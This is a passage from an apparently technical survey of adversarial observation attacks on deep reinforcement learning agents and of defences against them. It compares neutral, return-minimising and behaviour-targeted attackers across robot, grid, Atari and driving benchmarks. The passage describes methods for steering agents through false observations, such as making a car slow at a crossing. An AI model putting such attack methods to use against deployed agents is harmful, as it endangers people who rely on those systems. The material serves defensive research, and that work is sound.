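Lin and colleagues count attacked steps, Sun and colleagues report rewards at equal distance budgets, and Bai and colleagues report success rates. None of them compares neutral and targeted attackers at an equal flip rate. When a targeted attack does more damage than a neutral one at the same distance budget, it may have caused more action flips, more harmful flips, or both.

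In a side experiment that suggests when the number of flips stops mattering, Sun and colleagues took a DQN agent trained on Pong, picked target actions at random, and let a gradient attack change each pixel by at most 0.005. The agent took the target action every time. The same attack on an image classifier with a similar network produced the target label only 15% of the time. They suggest the results differ because training a classifier pushes the correct label's score well above the others, while a DQN agent only learns to estimate action values, which may be close together.

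At that distance, an attacker can flip every action of the Pong agent and choose each replacement. Any remaining difference between neutral and targeted attackers would come from which flips they choose and when. The distance budgets in the Atari table are 5 to 25 times smaller, so the attackers there probably differed in how many actions they could flip.

In the robot experiments, the agents acted deterministically, so the literal flip rate was close to 100% for every attack. The flip rate is therefore little use for comparing the attacks, even though the Ant robot's score ranged from 5,261 under random noise to −2,580 under PA-AD. To compare them better, one would need to know how far each attack moved the actions.

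The best comparison available comes from a toy problem in the same paper, with two states and three actions. The attacker can change the action probabilities in one state by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.2. With three actions, a change of exactly that size always gives a flip probability between 14% and 16%, so the attackers are nearly equal in flips as well. Sun and colleagues show in a plot that only PA-AD finds the lowest value. We used their published numbers to calculate what each objective leads to:

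| Objective in the attacked state | Action probabilities | Flip probability | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.22, 0.43, 0.36 | 0 | 1.56 |
| Maximise KL divergence | 0.05, 0.51, 0.44 | 16% | 1.69 |
| Make the most probable action less likely | 0.30, 0.27, 0.44 | 16% | 1.59 |
| Make the worst action more likely | 0.38, 0.35, 0.27 | 16% | 1.41 |
| Minimise the agent's value | 0.35, 0.44, 0.21 | 15% | 1.38 |

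Both neutral attackers help the agent. One maximizes the KL divergence, which grows fastest when the probability of the agent's rarest action approaches zero. That action is also the worst, so the attack makes the agent less likely to choose it. The other attacker discourages the agent's most probable action, which is only its second best, and this shifts some probability to the best one. The most harmful attack takes probability from the best action and gives most of it to the worst, with a slightly lower flip probability than the others.

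The neutral attackers can improve this agent because it plays rather badly. A well-trained agent already gives its worst actions almost no probability, and its most probable action is usually its best, so neutral flips would more often do harm. An experimenter could measure how much of the gap remains for well-trained agents by running MinBest, MAD and PA-AD against the same sampled policy, mixing each attack with true observations until all three reach the same flip probability, and comparing the scores.

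## Defence experiments: which adversary the agent was prepared for

A defence can reduce how often false observations flip the agent's action, or how much reward the agent loses per flip. Either way, the training method is based on an assumption about the attacker's goal, and a real attacker may have a different goal.

### Rarer flips and cheaper flips

Regularisation methods such as RADIAL penalise a policy during training if its actions differ between nearby observations. The penalty usually ignores which action replaces which, so these methods prepare the agent for a state-neutral adversary. Worst-case methods such as CARRL and WocaR maximise the lowest return that an attacker could force, so they prepare the agent for a harm-seeking adversary.

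Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2023), in *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, minimise regret, the difference between the agent's value without an attacker and its value with one. Computing this exactly would mean searching over every possible adversary, so they add up a simpler quantity step by step:

$$\delta(s_o) = R(s_o, a) - \min_{s \in N(s_o)} R(s, a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s_o')\big].$$

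Here $s_o$ is the observation, $a$ is the action the agent takes on it, and $N(s_o)$ contains every state within the distance budget. The first two terms compare the action's reward if the observation is true with its lowest reward in any state the agent might be in. The assumed attacker therefore tries to cause harm but looks only one step ahead. A driving agent trained this way might leave more room around other cars, so that a small error in measured distance makes no difference.

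One small test on a simulated highway measured both the agents' scores and how often the strategically timed attack by Lin and colleagues changed their actions. Every agent scored about 22 without an attack. The last three agents use versions of the regret method.

| Agent | Score under attack | Attempts that changed the action | Attempted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIAL | 4.16 | 5% | 6 |
| WocaR | 6.63 | 12% | 6 |
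| RAD-DRN | 9.9 | 40% | 6 |
| RAD-PPO | 18 | 10% | 7 |
| RAD-CHT | 20.1 | 60% | 8 |

Scores fell most for the agent with the fewest flips and least for the agent with the most, as one would expect if regularisation makes flips rarer without making each one less harmful. But the RADIAL figures are hard to reconcile. If the six attempts are per episode, the attack caused 0.3 flips per episode on average, so at least 70% of episodes had none and should have scored about 22. The remaining episodes would then need an average score of about −37 to bring the mean down to 4.16. Crashes may carry a penalty large enough to explain this, or the flip rates and scores may come from different episodes. The table is therefore better as an illustration of the difference between rare flips and less harmful ones than as a measurement of it.

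### Weighing the possible true states

In their later paper, *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, Belaire and colleagues replace the minimum in the regret formula with an average:

$$\delta(s_o) = R(s_o, a) - \sum_{s \in N(s_o)} b(s)\, R(s, a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s_o')\big].$$

The weights $b(s)$ are the agent's belief about which true state lies behind the observation. The simpler version, A2B, uses the KL-based weights from the cliff calculation, scaled to add up to 1:

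$$b(s) = \frac{\exp\big(D_{KL}(\pi(s)\,\|\,\pi(s_o))\big)}{\sum_{s' \in N(s_o)} \exp\big(D_{KL}(\pi(s')\,\|\,\pi(s_o))\big)}.$$

Suppose the cliff walker observes the inland square, where it goes forward, left or right with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. It may really be there, or it may be on the path, where the probabilities would be 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The KL divergence between these two distributions is about 1.46, so the path gets a weight of $e^{1.46} \approx 4.3$. The inland square gets a weight of 1, because its divergence from itself is zero. After normalising, the belief assigns the path a probability of 81%. Stepping right is harmless inland but earns −1 on the path, so its expected reward under the belief is −0.81, and training discourages it. The walker may learn to go forward while it is still inland.

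The example also shows that A2B always gives the lowest weight to the possibility that the observation is true, no matter how rare attacks are. But this belief affects only a penalty, which has a weight of 0.2 in the experiments, and the agent otherwise learns to maximise ordinary reward.

The second version, A3B, also considers what else the attacker could have shown. For each candidate state it runs a 50-step gradient attack to find a disruptive observation $\nu(s)$. Let $\Delta(x,s) = D_{KL}(\pi(x)\,\|\,\pi(s))$ measure how much the action probabilities change if the attacker shows $x$ in state $s$. Each candidate state then gets a score $z(s)$, which sets its share of the belief:

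$$z(s) = \frac{\Delta(s_o, s)}{\Delta(\nu(s), s)}, \qquad b(s) \propto e^{z(s)}.$$

If a much more disruptive observation was available from state $s$, the score is low, on the reasoning that an attacker would have shown that one instead.

That reasoning fits a state-neutral attacker, who would show the cliff walker observation A, but not a harm-seeking one, who would show B. If the walker is on the path and sees A, the path gets a score of 1 and a weight of 2.7 before normalising. If it sees B, the score is 0.29 and the weight is 1.3, so the agent gives its true position less weight when the false observation is more dangerous. A2B has the same problem, with weights of 2.5 and 1.3.

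The reward term partly offsets this, because a fall still counts as a large loss once the belief gives the path any weight. The exact weights also may not matter much. In HalfCheetah, the score under attack was almost the same with two sampled states as with ten (4,981 and 4,986), even though a belief over two states can't distinguish much.

Belaire and colleagues also prove that $\delta$ differs from the true loss by at most $\gamma K \Xi/(1-\gamma)$, where $K$ is the highest value of any state and $\Xi$ bounds the total variation distance between the next observation the agent expects and the one it gets. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $K = 100$ and $\Xi = 0.01$, the permitted error is 99, almost the entire return, so the case for the method rests on its experiments.

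### Scores under neutral and return-minimising attacks

The next table gives average scores for simulated robots under no attack, MAD (which is state-neutral) and PA-AD (which learns to minimise the agent's return). PPO is the undefended agent and RAD is the 2023 regret method.

| Robot | Attack | PPO | RADIAL | WocaR | RAD | A2B | A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | None | 4,128 | 3,737 | 3,136 | 3,473 | 3,710 | 3,766 |
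| | MAD | 1,110 | 2,401 | 1,510 | 2,783 | 3,240 | 3,370 |
| | PA-AD | 167 | 2,288 | 2,387 | 2,403 | 2,441 | 2,580 |
| Walker2d | None | 5,002 | 5,251 | 4,594 | 4,743 | 4,760 | 5,341 |
| | MAD | 680 | 3,895 | 3,928 | 3,922 | 4,636 | 5,025 |
| | PA-AD | 427 | 3,703 | 3,895 | 3,864 | 3,997 | 4,931 |
| HalfCheetah | None | 5,794 | 4,724 | 5,220 | 4,426 | 5,192 | 5,538 |
| | MAD | 1,491 | 4,008 | 3,530 | 4,240 | 4,855 | 4,986 |
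| | PA-AD | −388 | 3,441 | 4,148 | 4,233 | 4,393 | 4,478 |
| Ant | None | 5,620 | 5,841 | 5,421 | 4,780 | 5,511 | 5,580 |
| | MAD | 1,288 | 3,210 | 3,520 | 3,647 | 3,824 | 4,071 |
| | PA-AD | −121 | 2,567 | 2,779 | 2,756 | 2,821 | 3,205 |

The belief-based agents did best under both attacks on every robot, so a defence built around a neutral attacker also protected against a return-minimising one. But A2B's lead over the regret method was much smaller under PA-AD than under MAD. It fell from 457 points to 38 on Hopper, from 714 to 133 on Walker2d, from 615 to 160 on HalfCheetah and from 177 to 65 on Ant. This would be expected if part of A2B's advantage depends on the attacker choosing flips neutrally. A3B fits this pattern less clearly, since its lead over the regret method shrank on Hopper and HalfCheetah but hardly changed on Walker2d and Ant.

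The two attacks also ran under different settings, so comparing defences under the same attack is safer than comparing a MAD score with a PA-AD score. MAD could change each coordinate by up to 0.15. Belaire and colleagues give no distance budget for PA-AD, which they trained for 500 episodes against each finished agent. WocaR scored higher under PA-AD than under MAD on Hopper and HalfCheetah. With equal budgets, an attacker that had found the most harmful observations would have done at least as much damage as MAD, so PA-AD either had a smaller budget or had not finished learning.

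The paper also reports results for highway driving and Atari games, but the "MAD" column in those results may not show MAD. For several of the older defences, its scores are the same as those the 2023 paper lists under a learned attacker that minimises return. This might explain why the later paper describes MAD as "reward-based", which is true of that learned attacker but not of MAD on the robots.

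Some defences don't guess the attacker's goal in advance. Protected (Liu et al., 2024) prepares several policies and shifts between them according to the returns it gets under attack. After ten episodes of adjustment, it scored higher than A3B under PA-AD on all four robots (4,186 compared with 3,205 on Ant, for example), but without adjustment it scored lower on all four. Belaire and colleagues object that a self-driving car can't adapt after a catastrophe, and ten episodes could include several crashes.

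A3B, trained with a radius of 0.1, was fairly robust to stronger attacks of the same kind. Its HalfCheetah score under MAD stayed close to 5,000 up to a budget of 0.2, then fell to 3,896 at 0.3.

### Worst-case learning and worst-case action choice

Sun and Zheng's belief-enriched defence takes the opposite view of the attacker. The agent keeps a set $M$ of all true states consistent with its history, and picks the action whose lowest value over that set is highest:

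$$\max_a \min_{m \in M \cap B(\tilde s)} Q(m, a).$$

The agent uses the same minimum when learning the action values. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* separates these two uses by training a second agent that gathers the same kind of experience under attack but learns ordinary, greedy action values. It then tests both sets of values with both ways of choosing actions.

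The main test is a 5 by 5 grid with a reward of 10 for reaching gold, −10 for a bomb and −1 for every other step. An attacker can show the agent its true square or one next to it. Episodes stop after 1,000 steps, so an attacker can also lower the return by keeping the agent moving in circles. All the attackers are neural networks that learned to minimise the agent's return. The "matched" attackers trained against the method of choosing actions they face in the test, and those facing the worst-case method can also see the agent's set $M$. The last column gives the lowest result across 21 learned attackers and the case with no attack. The scores are averages over 500 training runs.

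| Action values | Action choice | No attack | Matched attackers | Lowest of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | Greedy | 7 | −612 | −969 |
| Learned with worst case | Greedy | −15 | −690 | −976 |
| Learned with worst case | Worst case | −687 | −435 | −744 |
| Greedy values, attacked experience | Greedy | 7 | −564 | −950 |
| Greedy values, attacked experience | Worst case | −732 | −611 | −848 |

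Judged by the last column, most of the protection came from how the agent chose actions at test time. Switching from greedy to worst-case action choice improved the result in 89.6% of runs with worst-case values and 76.4% of runs with greedy values. Learning worst-case values added a smaller benefit. Experience of attacks alone did little, unsurprisingly, since the agent still learned the correct values of the true states and then acted as if its observations were correct.

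In the matched column, however, worst-case choice with greedy values scored slightly lower than greedy choice (−611 compared with −564), though its attackers had the advantage of seeing $M$. Against attackers that couldn't see $M$, worst-case choice scored −352.

The worst-case agent scored −687 when nobody attacked it, lower than its score under matched attacks. Because an observation could be false, the agent typically treats three or four squares as possible, and near a bomb no move looks safe in all of them. About 70% of its unattacked episodes ran until the 1,000-step limit. False observations narrowed the set to about 2.5 squares on average, so the attacks made the agent less cautious. Based on the averages in the table, this agent would earn more than ordinary Q-learning only if matched attackers were present in at least 80% of episodes. The experimenters suspect that one square is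 too large a distance budget for such a small map.

The disadvantage was much smaller on a continuous version of the grid, where the attacker could shift each coordinate by 0.25, half the length of a step. This test also included PGD-10, a state-neutral gradient attack that makes the agent's preferred action look less valuable.

| Attack | Ordinary Q-learning | Worst-case learning and choice | Greedy values, attacked experience |
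|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| PGD-10 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Matched search | −20.8 | 2.0 | −16.1 |
| Matched learned attacker | −18.1 | 1.3 | −14.1 |

PGD-10 flipped the greedy action in 28% of visited states but caused almost no loss of reward. The paper attributes the attack's weakness to this flip rate, but 28% is high, and it is more likely that the flips were harmless. On a grid, going up and then right often takes as long as going right and then up. The harm-seeking attackers had the same distance budget and reduced the ordinary agent's score by more than 20 points. Without their flip rates, we can't tell whether they also flipped more actions. Still, this is one of the clearest examples of a high flip rate being almost useless for predicting how much reward an attacker could destroy.

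In five of the ten runs, the experimenters also tested an agent that combined greedy values with worst-case choice. It scored 1.9 and 2.3 against the two matched attackers, so worst-case learning added no measurable protection.

On CartPole, an ordinary agent with worst-case choice and no further training scored the maximum of 500 under both random noise and a random search for harmful observations. With greedy choice, it scored 291 and 300 respectively. But worst-case choice requires a known distance budget, and in the continuous tasks it also used the exact equations of motion to update the set. On CartPole, it took 34 times as long to choose an action, and its score fell to 140 when the attacker could add a constant error of up to 0.10 to the pole's angle and speed.

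### Training against the strongest attacker

An agent can also learn while an adversary tries to minimise its return. *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary training with this worst-case training. Unlike the scores for the belief-based agents, its results use one stated distance budget for all attacks on each robot. SA-RL, like PA-AD, is a learned attack that minimises return.

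| Robot | Budget | Training | No attack | MAD | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | Ordinary | 3,081 | 1,763 | 79 | 823 |
| | | Worst-case | 2,101 | 2,225 | 1,032 | 1,799 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | Ordinary | 4,662 | 4,507 | 719 | 336 |
| | | Worst-case | 2,095 | 1,944 | 1,270 | 1,460 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | Ordinary | 5,048 | 918 | −213 | −69 |
| | | Worst-case | 1,412 | 1,402 | 1,079 | 1,216 |
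| Ant | 0.15 | Ordinary | 5,381 | 1,768 | −1,398 | −3,107 |
| | | Worst-case | 1,709 | 1,839 | 1,648 | 1,675 |

This directly tests whether preparing for a harm-seeking attacker protects against a neutral one. In one sense it does, because MAD changed the worst-case agents' scores by no more than 8% in either direction. But those agents scored poorly even without an attack. On Walker2d, where MAD does little damage, the ordinary agent scored more than twice as high under MAD as the worst-case agent. On Ant, the two scored almost the same.

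If PA-AD were the only threat, worst-case training would raise average reward only if the attacker appeared in at least 43% of episodes on Ant, 50% on Hopper, 70% on Walker2d and 74% on HalfCheetah. The same calculation for A3B against the undefended PPO agent gives thresholds of 13% on Hopper, 5% on HalfCheetah and 1% on Ant. On Walker2d, A3B did better than the PPO agent even without an attack. The attack settings differ between the papers, so only the large gap between the two sets of thresholds means much.

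In the model of Li and colleagues, the attacker may show only observations that leave the optimal action unchanged. The optimal policy therefore has a flip probability of zero and loses nothing under attack, so it is also the most robust policy. This restriction excludes cases like the three-state example of Zhang and colleagues, where the attacker can make the best policy choose the wrong action in every state. But a trained network isn't the optimal policy, and permitted observations can still flip its actions.

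Li and colleagues attribute the gap to how training proceeds. Gradient methods stop at policies that no small change can improve. A very strong adversary creates many more of these stopping points, and the policies there are often robust but get little reward. Tessler and colleagues suspected something similar when an overly strong adversary kept their agent from learning to balance a pendulum. Li and colleagues' method, BARPO, adjusts the adversary's strength during training, and they report that it consistently outperforms plain worst-case training.

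Robustness to a learned attacker doesn't always extend even to random noise. In the 2023 regret paper, Belaire and colleagues tested PA-ATLA-PPO, whose training includes a PA-AD attacker. Random perturbations of up to 0.15 reduced its score from 3,449 to 1,564 on Hopper and from 6,289 to 3,414 on HalfCheetah. The regret-trained agent lost less than 2% on both. Hopper experiments usually use a budget of 0.075, so the noise there may have been twice as large as anything the agent had trained on. A larger budget wouldn't explain the HalfCheetah result, since 0.15 is common there.

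### Limiting the attacker by the harm it does

Schott and colleagues vary the strength of the training attack from state to state. Their reward-preserving attacks must leave a fraction $\alpha$ of the reward at stake within reach:

$$Q^{\text{attack}}(s,a) \ge Q^{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\big(Q^{\text{clean}}(s,a) - Q^{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big).$$

Each $Q$ is the value for an agent that has adapted as well as possible to the attack. If an action is worth 10 without an attack and 0 under the worst permitted one, then $\alpha = 0.6$ requires a value of at least 6. This allows a large perturbation in open country but only a small one on a narrow bridge with no way round, so the agent can still learn to cross the bridge.

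The value of $\alpha$ also determines how much reward the agent will give up for safety. If the attacker uses its full allowance, the agent prefers a safer action when the gain in the worst case is more than $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the loss without an attack. With $\alpha = 0.6$ that ratio is 1.5, so the agent prefers a detour that loses 2 points without an attack if it improves the worst case by more than 3.

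For neural networks, nobody knows the value of a perfectly adapted agent, so a slowly updated copy of the current agent is used instead. A second network predicts that copy's return for each state and perturbation size. The attacker checks 40 sizes and picks the largest that should preserve enough reward. It then draws the size at random around that scale, so some attacks exceed the limit. The perturbation's direction comes from a gradient that lowers the predicted value of the action, which makes the attacker harm-seeking.

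They fine-tuned a HalfCheetah agent against these attacks, with three training runs per setting. Agents trained at one fixed strength did well at that strength but poorly at much weaker or stronger ones. Drawing the strength at random from a range helped, but an agent trained with $\alpha = 0.6$ scored higher both at every strength tested and without an attack.

The main comparison uses the same kind of harm-seeking attack in training and testing, so it tests whether the defence carries over to attacks of a different strength, not to attacks with a different goal. It also suggests why a fixed flip-probability budget could be a poor choice for training. A 5% cap in every state would be too weak to teach the agent much in open country and could still make the bridge too dangerous to cross. This is an inference, because nobody has trained agents with such a cap.

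### Goals unrelated to reward

All the defences above that try to reduce the harm from flips measure that harm as lost reward for the agent. Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, point out that this measure can miss the attacker's goal entirely. An attacker might want a self-driving car to slow down at a certain crossing and cause a traffic jam, or to drive past a particular shop. The car may lose little reward either way, and the defender doesn't know in advance which behaviour the attacker wants.

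The BIA attack learns from a few demonstrations of the target behaviour. A network learns to tell the attacked agent's behaviour from the demonstrations, and the attacker receives a reward when the network mistakes the agent's behaviour for a demonstration. Unlike RAT, the method of Bai and colleagues, BIA doesn't need access to the agent's network, and one version doesn't need to see the agent's actions either.

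The experiments include the most direct evidence on whether a defence against one attack goal works against another. According to conference slides by Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2026), adversarial training that works against reward-minimising attacks was ineffective against these behaviour-targeted attacks, while policy smoothing gave strong protection. Smoothing here means regularisation that keeps actions similar on nearby observations, not adding random noise.

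The definition of a flip probability suggests why. If smoothing keeps the total variation distance at or below $\beta$ in every state, no attacker can raise the probability of any chosen action by more than $\beta$, whatever its goal. An agent trained only to lose little reward when its actions are flipped has no such limit. If slowing down at the crossing barely lowers its reward, the agent has little reason to resist it. Such training therefore protects only against goals that the agent's reward captures, while smoothing offers some protection against every goal. This argument is our inference, and testing it would require flip rates for both kinds of agent. It also depends on smoothing keeping $\beta$ small, since even a low flip probability per step can allow a serious mistake over a long episode.

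Smoothing a policy equally throughout an episode can make it worse at its own task, because some similar situations call for different actions. Yamabe and colleagues prove a limit on the attacker's gain for any target behaviour, and conclude that sensitivity early in an episode matters most. Their defence, time-discounted robust training, applies a strong smoothing penalty at the start of an episode and gradually weakens it. Compared with uniform smoothing, it improved performance on the original task by 28.2% with comparable robustness.

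The first-flip argument also gives more weight to early steps. A flip at step $t$ can affect at most $\gamma^t/(1-\gamma)$ of the discounted return, which for $\gamma = 0.99$ is 100 at the start and 37 at step 100. This is only an upper bound, and the most dangerous moment may come late. An attacker who wants a collision at one particular junction can wait until the car gets there. The weighting may not matter for a walking robot, which repeats much the same movements throughout an episode, because a memoryless policy smoothed in those states early on is equally smooth in them later. A car that reaches the junction only near the end of its journey would get much less protection there.
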